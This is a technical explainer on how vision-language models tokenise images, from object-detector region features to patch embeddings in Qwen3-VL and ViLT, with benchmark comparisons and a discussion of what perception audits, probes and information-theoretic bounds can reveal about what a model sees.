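# How visual tokenisation limits what vision-language models can perceive and what audits can find

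## How images become tokens, and what a perception audit tests

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read documents, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. Most current VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, with a large language model, which continues a sequence of text. The language model receives the image only as these vectors, which number a few hundred or a few thousand, and no later stage can recover a detail they don't contain.

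A model can therefore answer a question about an image wrongly either because the detail is missing from the vectors or because it is there but has no effect on the answer. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the model processes images, and tests that vary the right factor.

### From file to answer

Phones commonly take photographs of 4,096 × 3,072 pixels. In one such photograph of a street, a parked car's number plate is 160 pixels wide and 36 high, and its last digit, a 7, is 16 wide and 25 high. Someone sends the file to one of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asks for the plate number.

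Software first decodes the file into pixels and resizes the image. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) documents that Qwen models since Qwen2-VL resize the whole image. The number of vectors then increases in small steps with the size of the image, up to a limit called the token budget. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) uses a budget of about 2,500 vectors per image for Qwen3-VL. To fit that budget, the photograph might shrink to 1,792 × 1,344 pixels, which would reduce the 7 to about 7 × 11 pixels.

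The model then cuts the resized image into patches, here 16 × 16 pixels each, and a learned projection turns each patch into one vector. The street photograph yields 112 × 84 = 9,408 vectors. The vision encoder mixes information between these vectors over many layers, so each comes to reflect its surroundings as well as its own pixels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) identifies the encoder as SigLIP-2, a network pretrained on images paired with text, and reports that the team trained it further on images of varying resolution.

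The encoder's output passes to the connector, the layers that map it into the language model's input space. In Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, a vector that represents part of the image in the model's input sequence. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, gives the number of tokens for an image of height H and width W as HW/(16 × 16 × 4). The street photograph becomes 2,352 tokens. Each covers 32 × 32 pixels of the resized image, so the plate is about two tokens wide and half a token high, and the 7 covers about 8 per cent of one token's area.

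Shi and colleagues express this as the number of tokens that a target spans per side,

$$S = \frac{ms}{t},$$

where m is the side of the target in the original file (the square root of its width times its height), s is the factor by which resizing scales the image, and t is the side of a token in pixels. For the digit, m = 20, s = 0.4375 and t = 32, which gives S ≈ 0.27.

The language model finally takes the visual tokens in a row together with the tokens of the question, and generates an answer piece by piece. Everything between the file and the language model is the visual front end. With the notation of Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, who write $\mathcal{E}_v$ for the encoder and $\mathcal{P}$ for the connector, and with R added for decoding and resizing, the front end is one function of the image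 file x:

$$f(x) = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}_v(R(x))).$$

Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack, so f has to include those additions for this model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the original DeepStack, which feeds later layers with crops from a larger version of the image and so adds tokens and resolution. Qwen's version keeps the same grid and number of tokens and adds only features from other encoder depths. The same file thus gives different models different inputs, and even the number of tokens changes between neighbouring generations. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

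*Vision-Language Intelligence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how earlier systems moved from grid features, one vector for each cell of a convolutional network's feature map, to region features from an object detector. The detector, which takes the place of the patches and encoder in Qwen3-VL, is trained on a fixed list of classes, the detector vocabulary. It proposes boxes around likely objects and computes one vector per box. Other designs keep the encoder but add a discrete tokeniser, which replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned, finite list. The image then becomes a string of symbols, which *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) examines as if it were a language.

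### Images that no question can separate

Let x be the street photograph and x′ a copy in which the last digit is a 1. Suppose that f(x) = f(x′). The language model then receives the same input in both cases, whatever the question q, and the probability of every answer a is the same:

$$P(a \mid f(x), q) = P(a \mid f(x'), q).$$

Rephrasing the question does not help, and neither does a longer chain of reasoning or a stronger language model behind the same front end. Random sampling does not help either, because the generated text has the same distribution for both photographs.

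The argument assumes that f does not depend on the question. This is true of most current VLMs, because the visual tokens come before the question and the model's attention runs only backwards. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same point for its measurements. If a front end does use the question, the argument still works for one question at a time.

Resizing the street photograph turns 12.6 million pixels into 2.4 million. If both versions store colours at the same precision, there are far more possible photographs than possible results, so many photographs must share a result. This count doesn't show whether the photograph with the 7 shares its result with the photograph with the 1. Resizing usually averages neighbouring pixels, and the two digits may well leave slightly different shades of grey. For continuous vectors, exact equality is best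 treated as a limiting case. It is much easier to reach with a codebook, because small differences disappear when two vectors have the same nearest entry.

The argument also applies only to a single call. If a person or a software tool crops the plate from the original file and sends the crop, the front end processes a new image, in which the digit may span several tokens. Such a crop can add information about the targets, whereas Shi and colleagues prove that drawing a grid over the image already sent, or enlarging that image by interpolation, adds none.

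### Information that survives but cannot be used

A statistical version of the argument does not need exact equality. Let Y be the last digit, X the photograph and A the model's answer to a fixed question, over some population of photographs. The data-processing inequality says that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else:

$$I(Y;A) \;\le\; I(Y;f(X)) \;\le\; I(Y;X).$$

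Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Suppose the digit is a 1 or a 7 with equal probability, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the front end preserves half a bit. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to remaining uncertainty, no language model or prompt can then exceed about 89 per cent accuracy on average. A model that receives no information about the digit will still guess correctly half the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it received any.

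The inequality sets a ceiling. It does not say that a model will come anywhere near it, and this gap matters a good deal in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate it with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, and yet it is useless to anyone who cannot do the computation. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest expected loss that any predictor g in the set achieves,

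$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[X](Y)\right],$$

and usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without X:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition gives back ordinary mutual information.

As a toy version of the number plate, suppose two coordinates of a visual token each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the digit is a 7 exactly when they agree. Together they determine whether the digit is a 7, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear classifier can't extract any of it, because each coordinate alone is unrelated to the digit and no weighted sum of the two does better than chance in expected loss. A classifier that can multiply the coordinates extracts the whole bit. The amount of information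 that can be extracted therefore depends on which predictors are permitted, even when the token stays the same.

Processing can also increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. A vision encoder is valuable because it makes the information in the pixels easier to extract, even though it adds none. Enlarging a blurred plate by interpolation may help a model for the same reason. A newer model may also succeed where an older one failed on equally coarse input. Shi and colleagues tested two generations of Google's Gemini that receive the same number of tokens per image, about 1,090. To reach 0.9 in both recall and precision on controlled images, Gemini 3.8 needed targets of S = 0.76 and Gemini 4 needed 0.29. At least some of what the older model missed was therefore present in the resized pixels. An auditor who can only call the models from outside cannot tell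 whether the improvement is in the encoder or the language model.

### Four cases

The model can misread the 7 on the plate for several reasons. Resizing may have merged the digit's strokes with the background, so that the vectors no longer distinguish a 7 from a 1. Only another input, such as a crop or a higher-resolution image, would then help.

Information about the digit may have reached the vectors but be unreadable, in which case the vectors differ between the two photographs but no available extraction method recovers the digit. Whether the digit is readable always depends on the methods used. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reviews evidence that a readout which first selects the relevant patches can recover which colour goes with which shape, whereas one that averages over all patches performs poorly in cluttered scenes. Averaging 2,352 tokens would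 likewise obscure the two or three that contain the plate.

A digit may also be recoverable from the model's internal vectors but not used in its answer. A small classifier might find a 7 in those vectors while the model answers 1, perhaps because the rest of the scene or the wording of the question favours a different number. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports this for colour, a simpler property. In the ten models it tested, a classifier could recover an object's colour about equally well whether or not the model went on to name it correctly.

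Finally, the model may report a digit without having seen it. It still returns a complete number when a grey rectangle covers the plate or when the photograph is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) named this behaviour and found no noticeable difference between descriptions of absent images and descriptions of images that were present. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) separates it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds an invented detail to an image it did receive. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured rates of the behaviour between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent across 14 models, on a test set that included unrelated and blank images.

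The table shows what one would observe in each case after replacing the 7 in the original file by a 1.

| Case | Vectors | Classifier on the vectors | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | Carry no trace of the change | Cannot tell 7 from 1 | Unaffected by the digit |
| Arrived but unreadable | Differ | Cannot tell 7 from 1 | Unaffected by the digit |
| Readable but unused | Differ | Tells 7 from 1 | Does not follow the digit |
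| Reported without being seen | No visible plate, so nothing to change | Nothing to find | Names a digit anyway |

The cases can overlap. A model that confidently names a digit erased by resizing belongs in both the top and bottom rows. The last case also doesn't require an error, since an invented digit is sometimes correct.

### Audits, evaluations and coverage

A perception audit tests what a model takes in from images by examining its behaviour or its internal states. The auditor changes something in the image, keeps the rest as constant as possible and checks for an effect. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a task, such as logging every car that enters a car park. Its score depends on perception, knowledge, reasoning, lucky guesses and the service's image settings. That score may be exactly what someone choosing a product needs, but it is a poor guide to whether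 small digits reach the model.

Coverage is the share of the relevant combinations of object type, size, position and number that an audit tests. Suppose plates appear in the car park's camera images in four sizes and at nine positions, with one, two or three cars in view. That gives 108 combinations, and an audit that uses only large, central plates on single cars covers one of them. Adding photographs does not necessarily increase coverage, because ten test images that the front end maps to the same vectors amount to one test.

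Audits of answers require only access to the model. If the answers reliably differ between the photograph with the 7 and the otherwise identical photograph with the 1, an auditor can firmly conclude that the difference reached the model and had an effect. Unchanged answers don't establish the opposite, because they are compatible with any of the top three rows of the table, and further questions can narrow the choice only somewhat.

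In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) try to separate failures to recognise a subject from failures to recall facts about it. They asked four models factual questions about the things in photographs, such as where an insect is native. To check recognition, they asked whether the image showed the correct species, then asked the same about three wrong names of the same type. A model passed if it said yes to the correct name and no to the other three, which would happen one time in sixteen by random guessing. If a model recognised the subject but answered the factual question wrongly, they repeated that question with the subject's name included. They also blurred and compressed recognisable images until recognition failed. They caution that the resulting labels are defined by these tests and do not establish the causes of errors.

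Before any of this, they replaced each image with a white canvas and removed every question that any of the models could still answer. Together with a filter against yes/no and either-or questions, this cut the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979. The white-canvas step helps prevent models from getting credit for answers that don't depend on the image. But questions with guessable answers also occur in real use, and the filtered set is a poor measure of how models handle them.

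Replacing the image with a white canvas still cannot show how a model reached its answer when the image was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image, and treats the result as a proxy for whether the answer given with the image depended on it. The outputs alone cannot show this, because a model may read the 7 correctly from the plate and also guess 7 when the plate is missing.

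Audits of internal states examine the vectors directly. Comparing f(x) with f(x′) shows whether the two photographs still differ when they reach the language model. To find out whether the digit is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that its family of predictors can extract the digit, unless it relied on some other regularity in the data. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites control tasks as the standard safeguard, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does. It also warns against adding up drops in probe accuracy from layer to layer as if they were information lost. What Xu and colleagues call usable information can fall at one layer and rise again at the next.

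A probe can miss information that is present, and the language model may not use the information a probe finds. Veikherman and colleagues allow for both kinds of probe error by adding bounds to their estimates. They attribute 70.0 per cent of one model's errors and 84.4 per cent of another's to evidence that the model encoded but did not use, with lower bounds of 61.0 and 77.5 per cent. The bounds depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves on clearer and noisier versions of an image. The study covers colour, material and shape in two 7-billion-parameter models, so its figures may not apply to seven-pixel digits.

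Categories from different studies also do not match exactly. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) labels an error "prior override" whenever the model gives its habitual answer, such as "yes", whether or not its middle layers carried the correct answer, so such an error could belong in any row of the table.

Internal audits require the model's parameters, which developers of many commercial systems do not release. Even without them, Shi and colleagues inferred token sizes and budgets from the number of tokens that services bill for blank images. An outsider can then calculate how many tokens a plate in a given photograph will span before anyone asks a question about it, but not how the encoder processes those tokens.

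## Object-detector front ends and their fixed vocabulary

Between about 2017 and 2021, most systems that captioned photographs or answered questions about them took their visual input from an object detector, which supplied one region feature per box. Few current VLMs work this way, but the design is still instructive because one can compare the detector's vocabulary with what the model built on it could do.

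### How the detector turns a photograph into vectors

The design comes from Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, first uses a convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of vectors called a feature map. A small network then slides over this map. At each position, it scores how likely template boxes of several sizes and shapes are to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts their edges. Where two boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps only the one with the higher score.

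In its second stage, the detector cuts out the part of the feature map under each remaining box and resamples it to 14 × 14 cells. The last layers of the network then produce a probability for every object class and a more exact box. The detector again removes near-duplicates, this time class by class, and keeps the boxes in which some class has a probability above 0.2, up to 100 per image. Anderson and colleagues found in early experiments that the best 36 boxes worked almost as well.

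The vector for a box is an average over the cells inside it. *Pythia v0.1* (2018), which describes a question-answering system built on these features, gives the final grid as 7 × 7 cells, so that

$$v_i = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} h_{ij},$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the vector of cell j in box i and has 2,048 numbers. Anderson and colleagues' captioning and question-answering models use only these vectors and discard the predicted class names. Later systems also passed on where each box was. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *VinVL*, appended six numbers for its coordinates, width and height.

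The detector vocabulary comes from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images in which people described objects, attributes and relationships in their own words. Anderson and colleagues started with 2,000 object and 500 attribute classes, removed abstract ones with poor detection results, and ended with 1,600 and 400. They kept overlapping classes such as "person", "man" and "guy", and classes that are hard to enclose in a bounding box, such as "sky" and "grass". During training, the detector has a separate output for attributes such as colour, so the vectors have to carry some information about them.

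The detector does not necessarily find every class on its list reliably. When Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated it on Visual Genome, its mean average precision for objects was 8.7 out of 100. The score is low partly because the annotators left many visible objects unlabelled, so correct detections of those objects count as errors.

### Learning from the detector's labels

The systems that followed were transformers pretrained on pairs of images and captions, then adapted to specific tasks. Much of the pretraining consisted of predicting hidden parts of the input. *ViLBERT* (2019) hides about 15 per cent of the words and image regions, usually by setting a region's vector to zero, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. For a hidden region, the target is the set of class probabilities that the detector produced.

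*UNITER* (2019) includes the same task and writes the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{c}(v_m)\,\|\,g_\theta(v_m)\big).$$

Here $\tilde{c}(v_m)$ denotes the detector's class probabilities for hidden region m, and $g_\theta(v_m)$ denotes the model's prediction. If the detector assigns the same probabilities to two breeds of dog, the model minimises the loss by predicting the same thing for both. If the detector mistakes a kite for an umbrella, the model learns to predict "umbrella".

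A second task in *UNITER* does not depend on class names. The model has to reconstruct the hidden vector itself, so the target keeps all the differences the vector contains, including those no class name captures. The 2023 survey *Vision Language Transformers* reports that LXMERT, another model of the period, combined class prediction with reconstruction. *ViLBERT* used only class prediction, partly because a reconstruction loss is hard to balance against the loss for words.

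Overlapping boxes made both tasks easier than intended, because a neighbouring box often shows part of the hidden one. *12-in-1* (2019), a later version of ViLBERT trained on many tasks, therefore also hides every region that overlaps the chosen one by 40 per cent or more. An auditor who covers an object's box to test whether the model needs it has to cover the overlapping boxes too.

Oscar, a 2020 model, brought the class names back as text. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model receives the caption or question, the names of the detected objects (tags) and the region vectors in one sequence. The word "surfboard" in a question can then directly match the tag "surfboard". An object for which the detector has no class gets no tag, so information about it can come only from the region vectors.

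### One photograph and three detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran three detectors on a photograph of young surfers on a beach and published every label each one produced. The first was trained on the 500 classes of the OpenImages dataset. The second was Anderson and colleagues' detector, and the third was VinVL, built by Zhang's group, with 1,848 object classes and 524 attribute classes.

| | OpenImages detector | Anderson and colleagues | VinVL |
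|---|---|---|---|
| Detections listed | 12 | 31 | 38 |
| People | 1 man, 1 boy | 1 man, 3 boys | 1 man, 3 boys |
| Boards | 3 surfboards | 4 surfboards | 4 surfboards, 2 "boards" |
| Sky, sea, sand, mountains | None | All four | All four |
| Shadows and reflections | None | Shadow | Shadow, reflection |
| Logos | None | None | 2, with colours |

A model behind the first detector gets no vector for the sky or the sea. The vectors it does get may still contain some information about them, because boxes include some background and each cell of the feature map reflects its surroundings. A model behind the second gets 31 vectors, or about 63,000 numbers, which cover the setting as well as the people. These vectors don't reliably show how many of each object there are. The detectors disagree about the number of boys, presumably because several boxes cover the same boy. They also label things differently.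 VinVL lists a gold bracelet and the older detector lists a "yellow, plastic hand", and both labels may well describe the same few pixels.

Suppose a jellyfish also lies on the sand, and nobody has labelled jellyfish in the training data. The detector might still box it as something else. If it doesn't, the jellyfish reaches the model only as part of a larger box, such as the one for sand. If it fills one of that box's 49 cells, it has a weight of about 2 per cent in the average. VinVL's list also excludes rare things, because Zhang and colleagues kept a Visual Genome class only if it had at least 30 labelled examples.

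Object detectors preserve some kinds of non-object information better than others. The vocabulary has attributes for some kinds of light and texture, and the VinVL detector labels the sky hazy and the hair wavy. It finds two logos and gives their colours, but the vocabulary has no classes for what a logo shows. Averaging the 49 cell vectors in a box loses information about how things are arranged inside it, because the average is the same in any order. Some of that information remains because each cell vector already depends on its neighbours.

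Object-detector front ends handle text worst. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) followed the usual practice of shrinking images until the shorter side was at most 600 pixels and the longer at most 1,000. The street photograph from the previous section would shrink to 800 × 600, and the last digit of the number plate to about 3 × 5 pixels. Even if the detector boxed the plate, no object class would require it to distinguish a 7 from a 1.

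The limit on boxes can remove objects that the detector did find. A limit of 36 would drop two of VinVL's 38 detections in the beach image. A crowded scene would lose many more, starting with the lowest-scoring objects, which are often small or partly hidden. An auditor can check for this by comparing the boxes before and after the cut.

Finally, later training could rarely repair these losses. Anderson and colleagues kept the detector fixed while they trained the captioning and question-answering models, and most of their successors did the same. Many groups computed the vectors once and stored them, because the detector was so slow. If thousands of captions in the later training data mentioned jellyfish, the model could learn to make better use of the vectors it received, but the detector would still not propose a box for a jellyfish.

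### Does the vocabulary cap what a model can perceive?

Such a model can distinguish the contents of boxes more finely than the detector's 1,600 object classes do. The detector computes its class scores as $Wv + b$, with one score for each class and one for background. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, of which 1,600 are independent, whereas the box's feature vector $v$ has 2,048 numbers. So $v$ can change in at least 448 independent directions without affecting the class probabilities. Two objects with identical labels can have different vectors, and a later model can learn to use the difference.

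Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on VQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. A model that received only the question scored 55.5 per cent. Adding vectors from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and never trained on Visual Genome, raised the score to 64.8 per cent. Training the same network on Visual Genome raised it to 68.0 per cent. About three quarters of the improvement over the question-only model was therefore achieved without using the Visual Genome list.

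The vectors still depended on a fixed set of labels, because ImageNet has its own list of 1,000 classes. The boxes and tags still came from a detector trained on Visual Genome. They probably contributed little, because a different network with random weights in its last layers reached only 57.6 with them.

The vocabulary does affect accuracy, however. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors of the same design on different label sets and measured accuracy on the same VQA questions.

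| Training labels | Object classes | Attribute classes | VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, common objects only | 317 | 0 | 64.25 |
| Visual Genome, all objects | 1,594 | 0 | 66.51 |
| Visual Genome, objects and attributes | 1,594 | 524 | 67.86 |
| Four datasets, then Visual Genome | 1,848 | 524 | 68.39 |

Using five times as many object classes raised the score by 2.3 points, and adding attributes raised it by another 1.4. The 317 common classes included 79 of the 80 classes in COCO, the source of the VQA photographs, but lacked sky, water and mountains, which people evidently ask about.

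A longer list could help by improving the vectors or by producing boxes in more places. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues took boxes from one source and computed the vectors with another network. Anderson and colleagues' network scored 68.5 with its own boxes and 63.8 with boxes that people had drawn around COCO's 80 object classes, even though the hand-drawn boxes were accurately placed. Adding hand-drawn regions for COCO's 91 background classes, such as sky, raised the score to 66.7. The hand-drawn boxes were probably also fewer, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the vocabulary. Still, it suggests that much of the harm from a short list comes from leaving parts of the image without their own vector.

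Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They used only the grid features from trained detectors, so no region could go missing. VQA accuracy was 62.5 with a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes and 64.4 with one trained on Visual Genome. Without attribute training, the Visual Genome detector fell to the level of the COCO one, so its 1,600 object classes gave no visible advantage over 80. However, Zhang and colleagues found some benefit from a longer object list when they averaged over many kinds of boxes and grids, so the list probably affects the vectors too.

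The VinVL detector is weaker evidence about vocabulary than it may seem, because it added only about 250 object classes while also using a larger network and increasing the number of training images from about 100,000 to 2.5 million. Replacing the older detector with VinVL and repeating the pretraining raised VQA accuracy from 73.2 to 76.0, and accuracy on NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of photographs, from 78.4 to 83.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute 95 per cent of the VQA gain to the new vectors. In runs without the later pretraining, the larger network trained on Visual Genome alone scored 69.1, compared with 68.5 for the old detector, and adding the other datasets raised the score to 71.3. Most of the gain from those datasets probably came from more examples of familiar objects rather than from more object classes.

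All of these figures are averages over the questions in VQA, which shares its photographs with COCO and, in large part, with Visual Genome. If the detector never drew a box around an object that is rare in all three datasets, such as a jellyfish, the average would hardly change, so these figures provide little evidence about such objects.

### Captions for unfamiliar objects

The nocaps benchmark was meant to test unfamiliar objects. It has 166,100 human captions for 15,100 images. *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning* (2022), a review, reports that about 400 of its object classes have almost no captions in the training data. *nocaps* (2018) sorts the images by whether their objects match COCO's 80 classes, with "in-domain" images showing familiar objects and "out-of-domain" images showing new ones.

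Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector in VIVO, an existing captioning method, with VinVL. The CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match those that people wrote, rose from 89.0 to 98.0 on in-domain test images but fell from 80.1 to 78.0 on out-of-domain ones. The out-of-domain score also fell on the validation images. Human captions scored 91.6 on the out-of-domain test images. The combined system still beat the human captions overall, by 92.5 to 85.3, because its higher scores on images of familiar objects offset its out-of-domain shortfall.

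The new detector may not have caused the fall, because the original VIVO results used constrained beam search and the combined system did not. This method of generating text forces names from the detector into the caption, and it mostly helps with objects that the captioning model has rarely seen in text. The overall score is also a poor measure of performance on new objects.

The "novel" objects in nocaps are also new only to the training captions. The rules allow detectors to learn from OpenImages, which defines the new classes, and Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on it to supply tags. So nocaps tests whether a system can describe objects that its detector can already name, and doesn't test what happens outside the detector's vocabulary. It also leaves out 87 OpenImages classes, some of them, such as armadillos, because the available images contained none. Audits that start from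 a list of objects, such as CHAIR and POPE, have a similar gap in coverage.

To test what a region contributes, one can hide it and see how the model's predictions change. *One does not fit all!* (Geigle, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Frank and colleagues that hid parts of the image to see the effect on predicted words, and parts of the text to see the effect on predicted image content. Unlike a probe, this design can show that a model uses a region. However, when the predicted image content is a detector class, the test cannot detect any change that doesn't affect the class probabilities.

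### Regions, grids and patches

Anderson and colleagues had good reason to prefer regions, because their model scored 63.2 per cent on VQA with regions and 59.4 per cent with the best grid they tried. The advantage was greatest for questions about numbers. But the training data also differed, since the grid came from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the regions came from one also trained on Visual Genome.

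Jiang and colleagues removed this difference by taking the detector trained on Visual Genome, discarding the steps that deal with boxes, and reading the grid from the same layer that had supplied the region vectors. Question-answering accuracy was 63.6 with the grid and 64.3 with regions. They then changed the detector's training so that it had to represent each region with a single vector. Grid accuracy rose to 64.4, although average precision in object detection fell from 4.1 to 2.9.

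*Grid-VLP* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to models pretrained on images and text. The figures below are VQA accuracies. Each study used its own questions and models, so the figures can only be compared within a row.

| Comparison | Regions | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, smaller network | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, larger network and stronger VQA model | 72.0 | 72.6 |
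| Yan and colleagues | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, largest network | 70.6 | 69.4 |

Zhang and colleagues are the exception, and their grid figure rests on a single run. Boxes seem to make little difference to this benchmark once the training data are the same. The detector vocabulary could still matter, because Yan and colleagues also trained their grid network on Visual Genome's objects and attributes before freezing it. Their model couldn't miss an object by failing to box it, but the same labels had still shaped its vectors.

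Geigle and colleagues compared three ready-made front ends on six tasks. The regions came from VinVL, and the grid and patches came from two versions of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Regions were best for questions that require several steps of reasoning, scoring 55.3 per cent on the GQA benchmark against 51.5 for the grid and 51.6 for patches. The grid was best at matching photographs with captions and at recognising hateful memes. On one matching task, regions scored 50.8 and patches 46.3, but the two together scored 58.7. Each must have supplied information that the other lacked or made hard to extract.

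Geigle and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled comparison of formats, because the encoders also differed in training data and objectives. The results still count against using a single task to judge how much a front end preserves, since VinVL would have ranked first in an audit based on GQA and last in one based on memes.

Speed gave developers a more immediate reason to switch from regions to grids. Jiang and colleagues found that a system using regions took 889 milliseconds per image, while one using a grid took 18. Selecting boxes and computing their vectors took up 98 per cent of the region system's time. With a much larger network, Yan and colleagues measured 572 milliseconds for regions and 221 for a grid.

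Grids also made it easy to train the whole system at once, so that wrong answers could change how the network processed pixels. Jiang and colleagues began with a network that had learned only from tags on 92 million photographs. Joint training and an added module that combined several resolutions raised its accuracy from 65.0 to 66.6, slightly above the 66.1 of the system with fixed regions. A good score no longer required human-annotated boxes, and in principle the front end could now learn about objects such as jellyfish from captions.

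In 2021, ViLT went further and replaced the convolutional network with a learned projection of pixel patches. Training tasks that had relied on the detector's labels needed a substitute, and several models took their targets from learned codebooks. Patches cover the whole image regardless of its content, so an object no longer needs to resemble one of the detector's training classes to be included in the input. The drawback is a long sequence, in which many tokens may represent empty sky or the same wall.

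### Object tokens in robot models

The computation needed to process many patch tokens is one reason object-based tokens have come back in robotics. A vision-language-action model is a VLM adapted to output robot movements, and it has to process a new camera image every few movements. OpenVLA, an openly available example, divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches. *Focusing on What Matters* (Bendikas, Dijkman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Oat-VLA, a variant that replaces these with 16 tokens.

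Seven of the 16 stand for objects. A separate network divides the image into seven masks, groups of patches that seem to belong together, and Oat-VLA averages the encoder's vectors in each. If $M_n$ is the set of patches in mask n and $v_k$ the vector of patch k, the token is

$$t_n = \frac{1}{|M_n|}\sum_{k \in M_n} v_k.$$

The network that makes the masks was trained without class labels, so it isn't restricted to a fixed list of objects. A jellyfish can have its own mask if it stands out from the sand. Otherwise the front end closely resembles the one from 2017. It still has a fixed limit, now seven tokens instead of 36, and averaging still obscures how the parts of an object are arranged. In a scene with ten objects, some must share a token with others or with the background.

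Bendikas and colleagues acknowledge that object tokens discard fine detail that a robot needs when it is about to grasp something, so the other nine tokens are ordinary patches in a 3 × 3 block around the gripper. Oat-VLA finds the gripper with a small Faster R-CNN trained on a few thousand labelled frames, in effect a detector whose vocabulary has one entry. It does not add these detailed patches for objects far from the gripper.

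The reduction did not hurt performance on the tasks tested. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Oat-VLA succeeded in 78.6 per cent of attempts and OpenVLA in 76.5. Oat-VLA also processed about twice as many training examples per second. With a real robot arm, it completed 29 of 49 attempts at placing objects, while OpenVLA completed 20 of 49. A two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. Oat-VLA's additional round of training to adapt it to the new tokens may also have contributed.

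The results varied widely between tasks. Oat-VLA put a zucchini in front of a green cube in all four attempts, while OpenVLA never did. With a red cube and a brown bag, Oat-VLA succeeded in two of six attempts and OpenVLA in three. These tasks involve a few large, distinct objects on a table, for which seven masks are probably enough. They don't test whether seven would be enough for a cluttered drawer, or for a robot that has to read a label before it picks up a bottle.

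## Patch embedding: cutting pixels into a grid

Most current VLMs start by cutting the image into equal squares, regardless of where its objects are, and turning each square into a vector. The method comes from the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier from 2020.

An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches with sides of P pixels, yields

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so patch i flattens into a list $x_i$ of 3P² numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix E and adds a learned vector $p_i$ that depends only on the patch's position:

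$$z_i = E x_i + p_i .$$

The result $z_i$ is a vector of D numbers, where D is the width of the model. The same matrix is applied to every patch of every image. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 vectors. The patch embedding handles each patch separately, and later layers mix information between patches.

### ViLT and the predefined vocabulary

*ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) replaces the object detector with patch embedding. The model feeds patch vectors and word vectors into one transformer, with no separate vision encoder. It uses 32-pixel patches and a width of 768, so E has about 2.4 million weights. Images have a shorter side of 384 pixels and a longer side of at most 640, so each image has at most 240 patches.

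Kim and colleagues replaced the object detector with patches in ViLT partly for speed and partly because, they argued, a model that relies on a detector is limited by its "predefined visual vocabulary". This somewhat overstates the limit, since region features distinguish more than the class names do, but patches do remove the risk that the detector fails to draw a box around an object. Labels still influenced ViLT indirectly, because its transformer started from the weights of a ViT trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

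The table compares ViLT with earlier models, including two versions of Pixel-BERT, a 2020 model that uses grid features. Accuracies are percentages, and times are approximate.

| Model | Visual input | Time per image (ms) | VQA | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | Regions | 900 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| VinVL | Regions | 650 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| Pixel-BERT, larger network | Grid | 160 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Pixel-BERT, smaller network | Grid | 60 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
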